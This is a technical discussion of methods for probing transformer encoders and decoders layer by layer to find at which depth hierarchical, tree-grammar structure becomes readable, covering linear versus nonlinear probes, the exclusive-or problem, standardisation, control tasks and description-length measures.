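Masked tokens need separate treatment. At layer zero, a masked token's vector contains only its position and the mask symbol, so a probe on it performs at chance. In the copying tree, a probe for the height-2 ancestor would start at an accuracy of 0.50 on a masked token and 0.82 on a visible one. Both could rise to 0.878, because the three remaining tokens of the block predict the ancestor as accurately as all four. Mixing is therefore much easier to detect on masked tokens, although in other data masking may lower the maximum accuracy a probe can reach.

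Training also treats masked and visible tokens differently. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' masked-token task, the loss depends only on the final vector at the masked position, so training does not directly push the last layer to encode ancestors in the visible tokens' vectors. BERT's training, by contrast, leaves some of the tokens chosen for prediction unchanged, so any visible token might be one the model has to predict. Results from masked positions may therefore not carry over to visible ones, and pooling the two would be unwise.

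### Reading many positions with learned weights

Allen-Zhu and Li wanted to read every position at once without fitting an enormous probe. Their models have 768 coordinates per vector, so a 300-token string from one of their grammars supplies 230,400 numbers, and an ordinary linear probe would need a separate weight for each of them, for every position whose ancestor it was to predict. They used a weighted sum over positions instead:

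G_i(x) = Σ_r Σ_k w_(r, i→k) f_r(E_k(x))

Here E_k(x) is the vector at position k, each f_r is a linear function that outputs a score for every hidden symbol, and G_i(x) is the resulting prediction for the ancestors of token i. The index r runs over 16 "heads". The weight w_(r, i→k) sets how much position k contributes to the prediction for token i. It comes from a softmax over dot products of trainable position vectors, as in attention, but it depends only on i and k, not on the tokens, so the probe is still linear in the model's vectors.

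The researchers trained five kinds of decoder based on the 12-layer GPT-2 small, and one encoder, DeBERTa, a relative of BERT that they resized to match. An untrained decoder served as a baseline. The table gives the probe's accuracy, in per cent, on final-layer vectors for the hardest of seven grammars. The paper's levels are converted to heights above the tokens.

| Height of ancestor | Tokens governed | Decoder, absolute positions | Decoder, relative positions | DeBERTa (encoder) | Untrained decoder |
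|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2–3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 2 | 4–9 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 3 | 8–27 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 16–81 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 32–243 | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that decoders encode the ancestors almost perfectly and that encoders may not learn the high ones very well. They suggest that a model can restore a masked token by matching patterns in only the 20 or so tokens around it. The conclusion about encoders seems too broad. DeBERTa was the only trained encoder in the comparison, and it scored above 99% at every height on five of the seven grammars, falling behind only on the two hardest. The long scales do look weak on the hardest grammar, where DeBERTa's score at height 5 is just nine points above the untrained decoder's. The untrained decoder probably does well at that height because three of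 the root's four equally likely rules begin with the same symbol, which makes the ancestor of an early token easy to guess from its position.

They then restricted the probe to position i, by setting every weight with k ≠ i to zero, or to i and its immediate neighbours. At the last token of a subtree, the restricted probe accurately read the subtree's symbol from the decoders. It could also tell whether a token ended a subtree, which the model would need to know to make much use of the symbol. The probe could not recover the high ancestors from DeBERTa's vectors at the same positions. This result is less informative for an encoder, because attention runs in both directions and the end of a span has no special status. The other positions in the span would have to be probed before concluding that no single vector carried the ancestor.

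Allen-Zhu and Li applied the unrestricted probe to all 12 layers of their decoders and found that higher ancestors became linearly readable only in deeper layers. Because this probe had access to every position, the result does not show at which layer the information reached a particular token. Finding that layer requires the restricted probe.

### The point within a layer

A probe can read vectors from several points in a layer. The usual choice is the residual stream, the running sum to which the attention and feed-forward steps add their outputs. A probe can also read a normalised copy of this sum, the attention output before the model adds it to the sum, or the activation, which is the wide intermediate vector inside the feed-forward step, after the nonlinearity.

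Only attention moves information between tokens, so a difference between a token's residual stream before and after the attention step reflects what that layer brought in from other positions. The attention output contains only what the current layer adds, so a label that reached the token two layers earlier may be missing from it but still present in the residual stream.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, measured how much the choice of vectors affects accuracy. They fitted more than 144,000 linear probes, at eight points in each layer. They tested 15 image encoders on 18 datasets, and nine decoder-only language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks. They always averaged the vectors over positions, and used the residual stream after the last layer as the baseline.

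In the image encoders, the best combination of layer and reading point used the feed-forward activation in 64.8% of the 270 pairings of model and dataset, and the residual stream at the end of a layer in 5.9%. The paper recommends the final layer's activation as a fixed choice. It beat the baseline in 63.7% of pairings, and in each of four model families, the 307-million-parameter model gained an average of 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Over all 15 models, however, the paper's figures give an average gain of only about 0.3 points, because the smallest of the supervised models lost 6.6.

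For the language models, Odonnat and colleagues recommend reading the normalised vector that enters the feed-forward step, 60% of the way up the model. This raised average accuracy in all nine models, by 2.0 to 3.5 points, and recovered 86% of the gain available from the best combination for each model. Reading the residual stream at the same depth raised accuracy by about half a point on average. The gains from the best combinations are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked those combinations by their test scores.

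These recommendations are for finding good features to classify whole images or documents, and they don't transfer directly to studying length scales. The activation is often about four times as wide as the residual stream, but width alone doesn't explain its advantage, since the equally wide vector just before the nonlinearity did worse than the baseline. Because of the nonlinearity, a linear probe on the activation amounts to a nonlinear probe on the residual stream, with the encoder supplying the probe's first layer. For a layer profile, the residual stream at the end of each layer is the simpler choice, because it contains everything accumulated at that token so far. The probes should read the same type of vector at every layer.

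### Putting the layers on a common scale

The coordinates of a vector can differ enormously in size, and the differences change from layer to layer. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in the decoder Qwen2.5-1.5B, while values in two other decoders did not exceed 30 to 40. In models with such extreme values in their middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers. Very large coordinates also occur in encoders. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that in its family of image encoders, a few coordinates grow with depth and are largest at the output.

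Standardisation removes these differences. For each layer, one calculates the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate over the training set, subtracts the mean, and divides by the standard deviation. One uses the same means and standard deviations for the test set, so that no information from the test examples enters the probe. Without standardisation, a layer can score badly because of its scale alone. A linear probe could in principle compensate for a small coordinate with a large weight, but researchers usually penalise large weights and stop the fitting after a limited number of steps. If a coordinate with standard deviation 0.01 carries the label, its weight must be 100 times larger than if the standard deviation were 1, which makes a penalty on squared weights 10,000 times larger.

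*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) standardises each layer for this reason and notes that most earlier work fitted probes to the raw vectors. The model's final normalisation is a poor substitute because training fits it to the last layer, and *DINOv3* warns against applying it to earlier ones. Scale may also explain part of Odonnat and colleagues' result for language models. They standardised the image vectors but fitted a penalised probe to the raw text vectors, which would favour reading the text vectors after the model had normalised them.

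Standardising doesn't equalise the number of coordinates, which matters when a study compares reading points or networks of different widths. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) reduced every layer of an image network to 512 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Accuracy hardly changed, so width didn't cause the differences between layers in that network.

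### One probe for all positions or one for each

A researcher who reads single tokens can fit a separate probe at each position or one probe for all of them. Separate probes can succeed even if the encoder represents the same ancestor along different directions at different positions. A shared probe applies the same function at every position, so a high score also shows that the positions have a common code, or at least one from which the probe can separate out position. If the shared probe fails but separate probes succeed, the information is present in a form that depends on position.

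The shared probe also gets more training data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues fitted one probe for each combination of layer and ancestor height on 16,384 labelled sequences, giving each probe 262,144 token vectors. A separate probe for each token position would have had 16,384. The effective sample size is smaller than 262,144, because tokens in the same block have the same ancestor and, after mixing, similar vectors.

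To test how much of the code was shared across positions, they also trained probes on only the first and last tokens and tested them at every position. Accuracy fell somewhat, which they attribute to the probes being unable to separate position from content at positions outside the training set. The ancestors still became readable in the same order across the layers.

Standardising the vectors with one mean over all positions leaves the differences between positions in the data. Using a separate mean for each position removes the additive part of the position signal, which may help a probe shared across positions.

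A shared probe is also more convenient for interventions, in which researchers change a vector to see whether the output changes. *Refit the Probe* (2026) fits one probe per layer across all positions so that the intervention removes the probe's direction throughout the layer. Separate probes would give a different direction to remove at each position.

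## Choosing a linear or a nonlinear probe

The probe is usually either the linear probe described earlier, softmax(Wh + b), or a small neural network with one hidden layer. The network can fit everything the linear probe can and much else. This is a drawback when the label is a parent in a tree, which depends on a combination of its children. The network can compute that combination itself, so it can predict the parent at a layer where the encoder has only brought information about the children together in one vector.

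### What a linear probe assumes

A token's vector may carry several variables at once, such as the token's own symbol, its parent and its grandparent. A linear probe works best if each value of each variable adds a direction of its own to the vector:

h = a₁(z₁) + a₂(z₂) + … + ε

Here z₁ is the value of the first variable, a₁(z₁) is what that value contributes to the vector, and ε is the part of the vector that the variables' separate contributions don't account for. The parent's contribution therefore doesn't depend on the other variables. Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted an equation of this form to a decoder trained on the Random Hierarchy Model, with all 63 nodes of a 32-token tree as variables. In the fourth of its five layers, the contributions they had predicted accounted for 55 to 95% of the correlation between vectors at different positions. Most of the remainder came from ε, so the additive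 equation was a good approximation.

The claim that networks generally store information this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, write it as

h = Az

where z lists the strengths of m features, most of them zero for any one text, and each column of A is one feature's direction. They distinguish this from the claim that a weighted sum of h's coordinates recovers each feature. People often treat the two claims as equivalent, but features can interfere with each other. If b is the probe's weight vector for feature i, its output is

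b · h = Σ_j z_j (b · a_j)

which equals z_i only if b · a_i is one and b · a_j is zero for every other active feature. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (1, 1). The probe for "cat" must then be (1, −1), which is neither feature's direction. Networks probably store many more features than they have coordinates, and then some interference is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues prove that if at most k features are active at once, the width required for linear recovery grows roughly as k², compared with roughly k for nonlinear recovery. Adding a constant and a threshold to the probe hardly helps. So a linear probe can miss a variable that has a perfectly good direction of its own, because too many others are active in the same vector.

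There are still decent reasons to expect linear features. Attention and feed-forward steps both begin by multiplying their input by a matrix, so a later layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature has its own direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) also reviews proofs that a softmax output trained with cross-entropy favours linear structure in the final layer. Those proofs don't cover the middle layers, where experiments usually find the clearest linear features. Nobody has a good explanation for why they are clearest there.

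However, the linear representation hypothesis is false as a general rule. Lee and colleagues' counterexamples include some decoders that arrange the days of the week in a circle, others that arrange the numbers in two-digit additions in a spiral, and a recurrent network in which token position forms concentric rings. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear almost certainly false for transformer language models, but says that many features are approximately linear over a useful range. The weaker claim that *some* features are linear is safe but nearly uninformative, because no counterexample could refute it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same.

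Lee and colleagues propose stating the linear representation hypothesis separately for each model, location in the model, feature and data distribution. The feature is linearly represented at that location if a linear map with weights W and bias b can predict it with an expected error below a chosen tolerance. A linear probe tests this specific claim, so a probing study doesn't need the general hypothesis to be true.

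A linear probe can also work on some curved arrangements. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a softmax probe can identify every day correctly. A linear probe fails on concentric rings because no straight line separates an inner ring from the one around it. For labels with a few discrete values, such as ancestors in a tree, the greater risk is that the code for one variable may change with the value of another.

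A linear probe can fail because of the label chosen. Lee and colleagues describe a decoder trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. A stone's colour depends on whose stone it is and whose turn it is, and cannot be inferred from either alone. Even successful linear probes can miss structure in such a model. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) shows that one can rebuild the separate Othello probes from a set of vectors for squares, a set for colours and a matrix that combines them.

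### A parent that is the exclusive-or of its children

The stone's colour is an example of an exclusive-or, the function that equals 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In a tree with two symbols, let a parent be the exclusive-or of its children x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose attention has brought both children into one token's vector, where they occupy separate coordinates, so that h = (x₁, x₂). This vector determines the parent completely. A linear probe gives it the score

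s(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

and for any choice of weights

s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = s(0, 1) + s(1, 0)

To be right every time, the probe would need negative scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive scores for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The sum on the left would then be negative and the one on the right positive, but they are equal. *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) credits this observation to Minsky and Papert. Fitting the probe by cross-entropy drives all three weights to zero, and it predicts both values of the parent with probability one half. A network with two hidden units, by contrast, can compute the parent exactly:

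parent = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

Accuracy can be misleading here because a line can classify three of the four pairs correctly, for instance by predicting 1 whenever either child is 1. A small imbalance in the training sample may lead a linear probe to that solution, and it will then score 75% even though the encoder has not computed the parent. Its cross-entropy will stay close to one bit, which is another reason to report cross-entropy along with accuracy.

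The exclusive-or is common in tree grammars. With two symbols, non-overlapping rules divide the four possible pairs of children into two sets of two, and there are three ways to do so. The parent can copy its left child, copy its right child, or be the exclusive-or of the two. The same pattern occurs inside larger lookup tables. With four symbols, a random table contains on average about 1.4 places where two left children and two right children form an exact exclusive-or between two parents.

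A nonlinear probe may therefore predict such a parent from a token's vector only because the vector contains both children. One child alone gives no information about the exclusive-or, so predicting the parent better than chance from a single token's vector shows that attention has mixed in information from other tokens. It doesn't show that the encoder computed the parent, because the probe may have done so. This caution applies to the results of Garnier-Brun and colleagues, who used two-layer probes. A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or from the two children, so its success is better evidence that the encoder did.

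A linear probe's success is better evidence that the model uses a feature, but it isn't proof. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of statements about cities and their negations. Linear probes on the decoder Llama-2-13B recovered the exclusive-or of "begins with Alice" and "contains the word not" almost perfectly, although the model had no apparent use for it. With shuffled weights, the probes did no better than the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach from the two features alone, so the effect seems to depend on what the model learned. Readers suggested interference as one possible explanation. If the model represents "Alice" slightly differently in negated sentences, a linear probe can exploit the difference.

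The effect isn't universal. One reader of Marks's post tested another model on the sentiment of product reviews, and the probes reached over 90% accuracy for each feature but at most 75% for their exclusive-or. Another reader found that probes of the 70-million-parameter decoder Pythia exceeded 75% for the exclusive-or only in the last layer and at one checkpoint in training.

Accidental combinations may also need larger probe weights than the variables they come from. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation* (2025), both a single input and the exclusive-or of two inputs are linearly readable, but the sum of squared probe weights is nearly six times as large for the exclusive-or. A penalty on large weights therefore favours the single input. If a parent becomes linearly readable only when the penalty is very weak, the encoder may not have computed it for a purpose.

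### How processing makes information usable

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn the idea of readability into a quantity, V-information. V stands for the set of functions that the probe may use. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any function f in V can achieve, where f[X](Y) is the probability that f assigns to the correct label Y after receiving the vector X. Define H_V(Y) in the same way for functions that ignore X. Then

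I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every function, this is the ordinary mutual information. Subtracting the probe's cross-entropy on test data from the label's entropy gives an estimate of the usable information. The height-2 ancestor in the copying tree has an entropy of one bit, so the best cross-entropies above correspond to 0.32 bits of usable information from one leaf and 0.63 bits from the whole block.

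For the exclusive-or, the quantities in bits are as follows.

| Content of the vector | Mutual information | Usable by a linear probe | Usable by a probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both children, in separate coordinates | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The parent | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Computing the parent from the children creates no information in the ordinary sense, but it raises the amount a linear probe can use from zero to one bit. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption, which adds no information for a reader with unlimited computing power but makes the message usable for everyone else. Linear probe scores can therefore rise with depth even though no layer adds information.

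The two kinds of probe can therefore give different layer profiles for the same label. If the parent is an exclusive-or of its children, the nonlinear probe's score rises at the layer where information about both children is first present at the same position. The linear probe's score rises at the layer where the encoder computes the parent, which may be later. Both profiles are useful for studying length scales, since the nonlinear one helps identify the layer where information from a longer stretch of the input arrives, and the linear one helps identify the layer where the encoder has summarised it.

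But an early advantage for the network need not reflect mixing. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probed for spatial relations in the text encoder of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. (Despite its name, this encoder attends only to earlier tokens.) A network recovered more spatial information than a linear probe from the early layers, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10. On the paper's measure, however, the network scored 0.214 at layer 2 and 0.218 on word counts alone, so it may have relied only on which words were present. The linear probe scored higher on the word counts, at 0.359. In theory a larger set V can't reduce the usable information, but with limited training data a network may not find the best function in its set.

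Comparing scores across layers raises another problem, because a deep layer may discard some of the word's identity while adding context, and a single score mixes the loss with the gain. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, fit one probe to a baseline B, such as the word embeddings, and another to B joined with the layer's vector H. The difference

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

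measures what the layer adds to the baseline. With this method they found that word class and similar properties were accessible in deeper layers than earlier comparisons had suggested.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) links this baseline to the floor, which differs in that the scientific question determines its contents. In a study of length scales, B could contain the tokens of half a block, and the gain from adding H would then measure what H supplies from beyond that half. A linear probe can miss this contribution. If B holds one child of an exclusive-or and H holds the other, the joined vector is again (x₁, x₂), and the probe's estimated gain is zero.

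### Span probabilities in encoders trained on an English grammar

Zhao and colleagues made an early comparison of linear and nonlinear probes at several length scales. They trained encoders based on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to predict masked words in sentences generated from their Penn Treebank grammar. The encoders had 1 to 12 layers, with 3 to 24 attention heads in each. Earlier researchers had suspected that syntactic probes work partly by using meaning to guess syntactic structure. The generated sentences have realistic syntax but no coherent meaning, which largely removes that shortcut.

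One set of probes recovered parse trees. For each word, the probe predicted the depth of the smallest phrase containing it and the next word, relative to that of the smallest phrase containing it and the previous word, and a simple procedure built a tree from these predictions. For the encoder with 12 layers and 12 heads, agreement with the true trees was 71.3 out of 100 with a linear probe and 73.7 with a network of 16 hidden units. Exact inference with the grammar scored 81.6, and probes on the embeddings scored below 41. A three-layer encoder did almost as well as the 12-layer one, scoring 70.0 and 72.6 with the linear probe and the network respectively, while a single-layer encoder scored 63.2 and 64.8. Probes fitted to artificial sentences scored 64.3 and 67.0 on real newspaper sentences, which means that much of what they had learned did not depend on meaning.

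The nonlinear probe gained only about two points on parse trees but much more on span probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used the inside-outside algorithm to compute the probability that each span of a given length was a phrase, taking the most probable phrase symbol, and divided it by the largest such probability. The probe predicted this number from the concatenated final-layer vectors of the span's first and last words. The table gives the correlation between predictions and exact values on newspaper sentences, for two encoders with 12 heads per layer.

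| Words in span | 12 layers, linear | 12 layers, network | 1 layer, linear | 1 layer, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

In the 12-layer encoder, the gap between the two probes' correlations grows from 0.05 at two words to 0.17 at four and 0.26 at ten. At ten words, the linear probe explains 26% of the variance and the network explains 59% (the squares of their correlations). The vectors at the two ends of a long span evidently hold much information that a weighted sum can't extract. The network's flexibility alone doesn't account for the gap, since the two probes did about equally well on the embeddings. However, the study's random-label tests, covered in the next section, favour the linear probe.

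The probe's target is itself nonlinear, because the probability of a span is the product of an inside and an outside probability. Zhao and colleagues prove that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm exactly and store every inside and outside probability in its vectors. Even if each had its own coordinate, a linear probe could not in general multiply them. This is the main reason the data don't support the conclusion that the encoder computes short phrases explicitly and long ones only partly.

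A linear probe on the joined vectors of a span's first and last words adds a score for the first word to a score for the last. It can't check whether a phrase that begins at the first word is the same phrase that ends at the last, unless one of the two vectors already contains the answer. Local cues are probably enough when the two words are adjacent, but in a ten-word span there are more ways for a plausible beginning and a plausible end to belong to different phrases.

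The gap also widens in the one-layer encoder, from 0.05 to 0.20, so most of the widening doesn't depend on how a deep encoder distributes computation across its layers. Because the span probes read only the embeddings and the final layer, their scores don't form a layer profile. Part of the decline with length may come from the targets, since the study has no separate floor for each span length.

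In Zhao and colleagues' proof, the layers handle length scales in a definite order. Layer ℓ computes the inside probabilities for spans of ℓ + 1 words, and a second set of layers then computes the outside probabilities from long spans to short ones. For the Penn Treebank grammar and a sentence of 25 words, this would take about 50 layers, 1,600 heads per layer and 80,000 coordinates per vector. An approximate version needs only 15 heads, but still about two layers per word. A 12-layer encoder can't be following this scheme literally, and the correlations are compatible with many other ways of finding phrases.

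No one seems to have directly replicated the span-length comparison. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) cites it, together with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, as a hint that transformers parse many spans in parallel. The paper itself gives a theoretical construction that parses in logarithmic time by running layers repeatedly and adding padding tokens to the input.

Parley's experiments come closest, but they use decoders and only linear probes. In decoders with 6 and 12 layers, trained on trees of varying shape, a linear probe could read the ancestor of the first nine tokens from about the middle layer onwards. Linear probes for the next token then improved through the second half of the network. This fits an inside pass followed by an outside pass. When all the trees had the same shape, a three-layer decoder needed no such second half, and after layer k a linear probe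 could make the best prediction possible with k levels of rules.

Parley's results are easier to interpret than the span correlations, because the labels are hidden symbols and the probes don't have to multiply probabilities. Without nonlinear probes, however, one can't tell whether an earlier layer already contained all the information needed to infer an ancestor.

### Fitting and reporting both probes

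It is sensible to fit both probes at every layer, using the same vectors and the same training and test split. Belinkov reviews a long dispute over which kind to prefer. Some researchers favor the most complex probe, arguing that it gives the best estimate of how much information is present, while others prefer simple probes because they can learn less of the task themselves. Several studies found that complex probes scored higher but ranked representations in the same order. Other researchers propose reporting accuracy against complexity for a range of probes, or using description length, which the next section explains. Reporting only the better of the two probes at each layer would be a mistake, because the resulting profile would switch between two quantities.

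A fair comparison requires enough data to train the larger probe. For a vector with 768 coordinates and a label with four values, the linear probe has 3,076 parameters, while a network with 256 hidden units has 197,892, about 64 times as many. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared probes on samples of the size typical in audits of language models. Linear probes detected bias in 69 of 72 cases, small networks in 53, and another kind of nonlinear classifier in 46. The paper concludes that the nonlinear probes lost more to sampling noise than they gained by capturing extra structure. If the network scores below the linear probe, the most likely explanation is overfitting or poor training. Plotting both scores against the number of training examples shows whether the gap is still narrowing.

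Regularisation, the penalty on large weights, can change a layer profile even after standardisation. Some combinations of standardised coordinates may still vary very little, so a probe needs large weights to read them, and Batra and colleagues note that such weights can also amplify noise from a finite sample. A strong penalty keeps the probe from reading labels that depend on these combinations, while a weak one lets it fit the noise. Because the best compromise may differ between layers, one should choose the penalty separately for each probe and layer, searching the same range of values each time and using a validation set separate from the test set. It also helps to report how the profile changes when the penalty is ten times stronger or weaker, since a peak that moves to another layer is weak evidence about the encoder.

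*Refit the Probe* is a good example of how to fit and compare linear and nonlinear probes. It fits linear probes with a fixed penalty, allows up to 10,000 optimisation steps, and marks a result as failed if the probe for any layer has not converged. At the layers that mattered most, it also fits a network with 256 hidden units, using four random seeds. The network improved accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points, which suggests that the linear probes missed little at those layers.

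*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) adds a check that takes little computation and applies to labels with two values. Besides a linear probe and a network at the same layer, it uses the difference between the average vectors of the two classes as a probe direction. This probe has no penalty to tune, so if it does about as well as the fitted linear probe, regularisation is unlikely to explain the result. If it does much worse, the label may still be linearly readable, because the difference of averages ignores correlations with other variables. In the "cat" and "happy" example, the difference of averages would give the direction (1, 0) if the two features were independent, whereas the best probe is (1, −1).

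## Running controls against spurious findings

If an encoder processes a hierarchy from the bottom up, a probe should first detect short-scale correlations in early layers and long-scale ones in later layers. Faults in the data or the probe can produce nearly the same pattern. Most controls for these faults take little compute because they only require refitting the probe on other labels, other vectors or a different split of the data.

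### Probes that memorise

A large enough probe can learn labels from almost any vectors that identify the input, whether or not the encoder represents those labels, by memorising the label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set as the real labels and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "bank" might always be labelled a preposition. The encoder could not have learned these labels in training, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on this control task.

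Hewitt and Liang's main test used word classes and ELMo, a recurrent text encoder with two layers above its embeddings. On the first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random control labels. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units gave 97.2% and 80.6%. A well-chosen penalty on large weights or a smaller training set could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the usual remedy at the time, mostly failed to raise it.

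Zhao and colleagues ran a similar control at every layer of their 12-layer, 12-head encoder. The real label was the relative phrase depth they used to build parse trees, and the control gave each word one of three values at random. The table shows accuracy on newspaper sentences for some layers.

| Layer | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | Network, real | Network, control | Network, selectivity |
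|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .606 | .758 | −.152 | .616 | .861 | −.245 |
| 1 | .760 | .677 | .083 | .771 | .793 | −.022 |
| 3 | .796 | .626 | .170 | .810 | .667 | .143 |
| 6 | .803 | .608 | .195 | .815 | .653 | .162 |
| 9 | .801 | .595 | .206 | .810 | .693 | .117 |
| 12 | .799 | .608 | .191 | .776 | .687 | .089 |

The linear probe is more selective at every layer, and its maximum of .206 at layer 9 exceeds the network's .162 at layer 6. So for parse trees, the network's small gain in accuracy is poor evidence of extra structure in the vectors. This may not hold for span probabilities, where the network's advantage was much larger. Zhao and colleagues report that selectivity there agrees with the gain over the embeddings, which was larger for the network.

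Selectivity can rise because the control score falls, as well as because the probe does better on the real task. Between layers 1 and 9, the linear probe's selectivity rises by .123, but only .041 of this comes from better scores on the real task. The other .082 comes from a falling control score, because individual words become harder to recognise in deeper layers. For the same reason, ELMo's first layer had the higher accuracy on word class (97.2% against 96.6%), but its second had the higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from word identity.

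In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) argue that control scores depend on the vectors as well as the probe. They compared the decoder GPT-2 with a copy whose weights they had reset at random. On random word labels, accuracy fell from 48.8% on the trained model to 35.8% on the random one for a linear probe, and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a neural network probe. They also tested prompting, in which they trained a prefix of 200 vectors to make the decoder itself output the label. Its control score fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. Prompting had the worst selectivity of the three methods. But on the random model it barely beat always guessing the most common word class, while both probes beat that guess by more than 25 points, which suggests that prompting learned the least by itself.

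The objection is sound, and it matters most when comparing layers or models. Two ordinary probes given the same vectors have the same word information available, so their selectivities are reasonably comparable. Across layers, plotting the real and control scores as separate curves is safer than plotting only their difference.

Word-by-word random labels also suit short scales better than long ones. In a tree with four token symbols, they test almost nothing, because a probe can easily read each symbol's random label from any vector that encodes the token. A decoy grammar would be a more useful control for the filtered tree. This is a second random rule table, applied to the same tokens, that assigns every block a different set of ancestors. The decoy ancestors are the same kind of function of the tokens as the true ones, but computing them would not have helped the encoder in training. If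 a probe reads both sets equally well, it is probably computing them itself from the tokens. Averaging over several decoys reduces the effect of any that resemble the true grammar by chance.

### Description length

Accuracy leaves out how much the probe had to learn to reach its score. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead count the bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. In their online code, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for a label with K values. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. Before each further block, both retrain on everything sent so far. The total length is

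L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels t_i + 1 to t_(i+1))

where t_i is the number of labels sent after i blocks, and p_i is the probability that the probe trained on those labels gives to the next block.

Suppose 16,384 labels each take one of four equally likely values. Encoding them without a probe takes 32,768 bits. If a probe guesses at random until it has seen 164 examples and then makes no more mistakes, the code takes about 328 bits. If it needs 8,192 examples, the code takes 16,384 bits. Both probes end with perfect accuracy, but only the first has found a simple relation between vectors and labels.

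Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's word-class experiment with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On ELMo's embeddings, the network was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the online code was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). On the first layer above the embeddings, the code lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits respectively.

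A second code, the variational code, counts the cost of the probe's weights directly. Instead of fixed weights it fits a distribution β over them, starting from a prior distribution α, and has length

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[ Σ log₂ p(label | vector) ]

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from α. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send. The method that Voita and Titov used also prunes units the probe doesn't need. For word class, 33 to 75 units remained in each hidden layer, compared with 137 to 481 for random labels. The two codes gave similar lengths. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes them as the standard ways to compute code lengths for neural networks. The online code is easier to use because it needs only an ordinary probe and progressively larger training sets.

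Description length depends on the number of examples and the entropy of the label, so code lengths for different scales are comparable only after dividing by the length of a code that doesn't use the vectors. The objection from *Probing via Prompting* also applies, since the code length of the random labels changes from layer to layer too. Hewitt and colleagues point out that description length complements V-information, which doesn't account for how many examples it takes to find the best probe.

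### Scales that predict one another

A probe may also predict a long-scale label from short-scale information that the vector contains. The floor for a label guards against this when we know which tokens could have supplied the information. But a vector in the middle of an encoder may mix information about tokens, their parents and their grandparents, which are all correlated.

Cagnetta and Acevedo measured the size of this effect in a decoder trained on the Random Hierarchy Model, with 32 symbols and eight rules for each. If a symbol is written as 32 numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, a linear probe can be scored by the share of their variance it explains. Wherever the vector encoded a parent's children, a linear probe recovered 11 to 23% of the parent's variance. One can estimate this range from the grammar. Each symbol appears as the left child in eight rules on average, usually with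 different parents, so knowing the left child narrows the parent from 32 candidates to about eight. That accounts for roughly 12% of the variance, and a weighted sum over both children explains about twice as much. A probe score in this range is therefore no evidence that the decoder has computed the parent.

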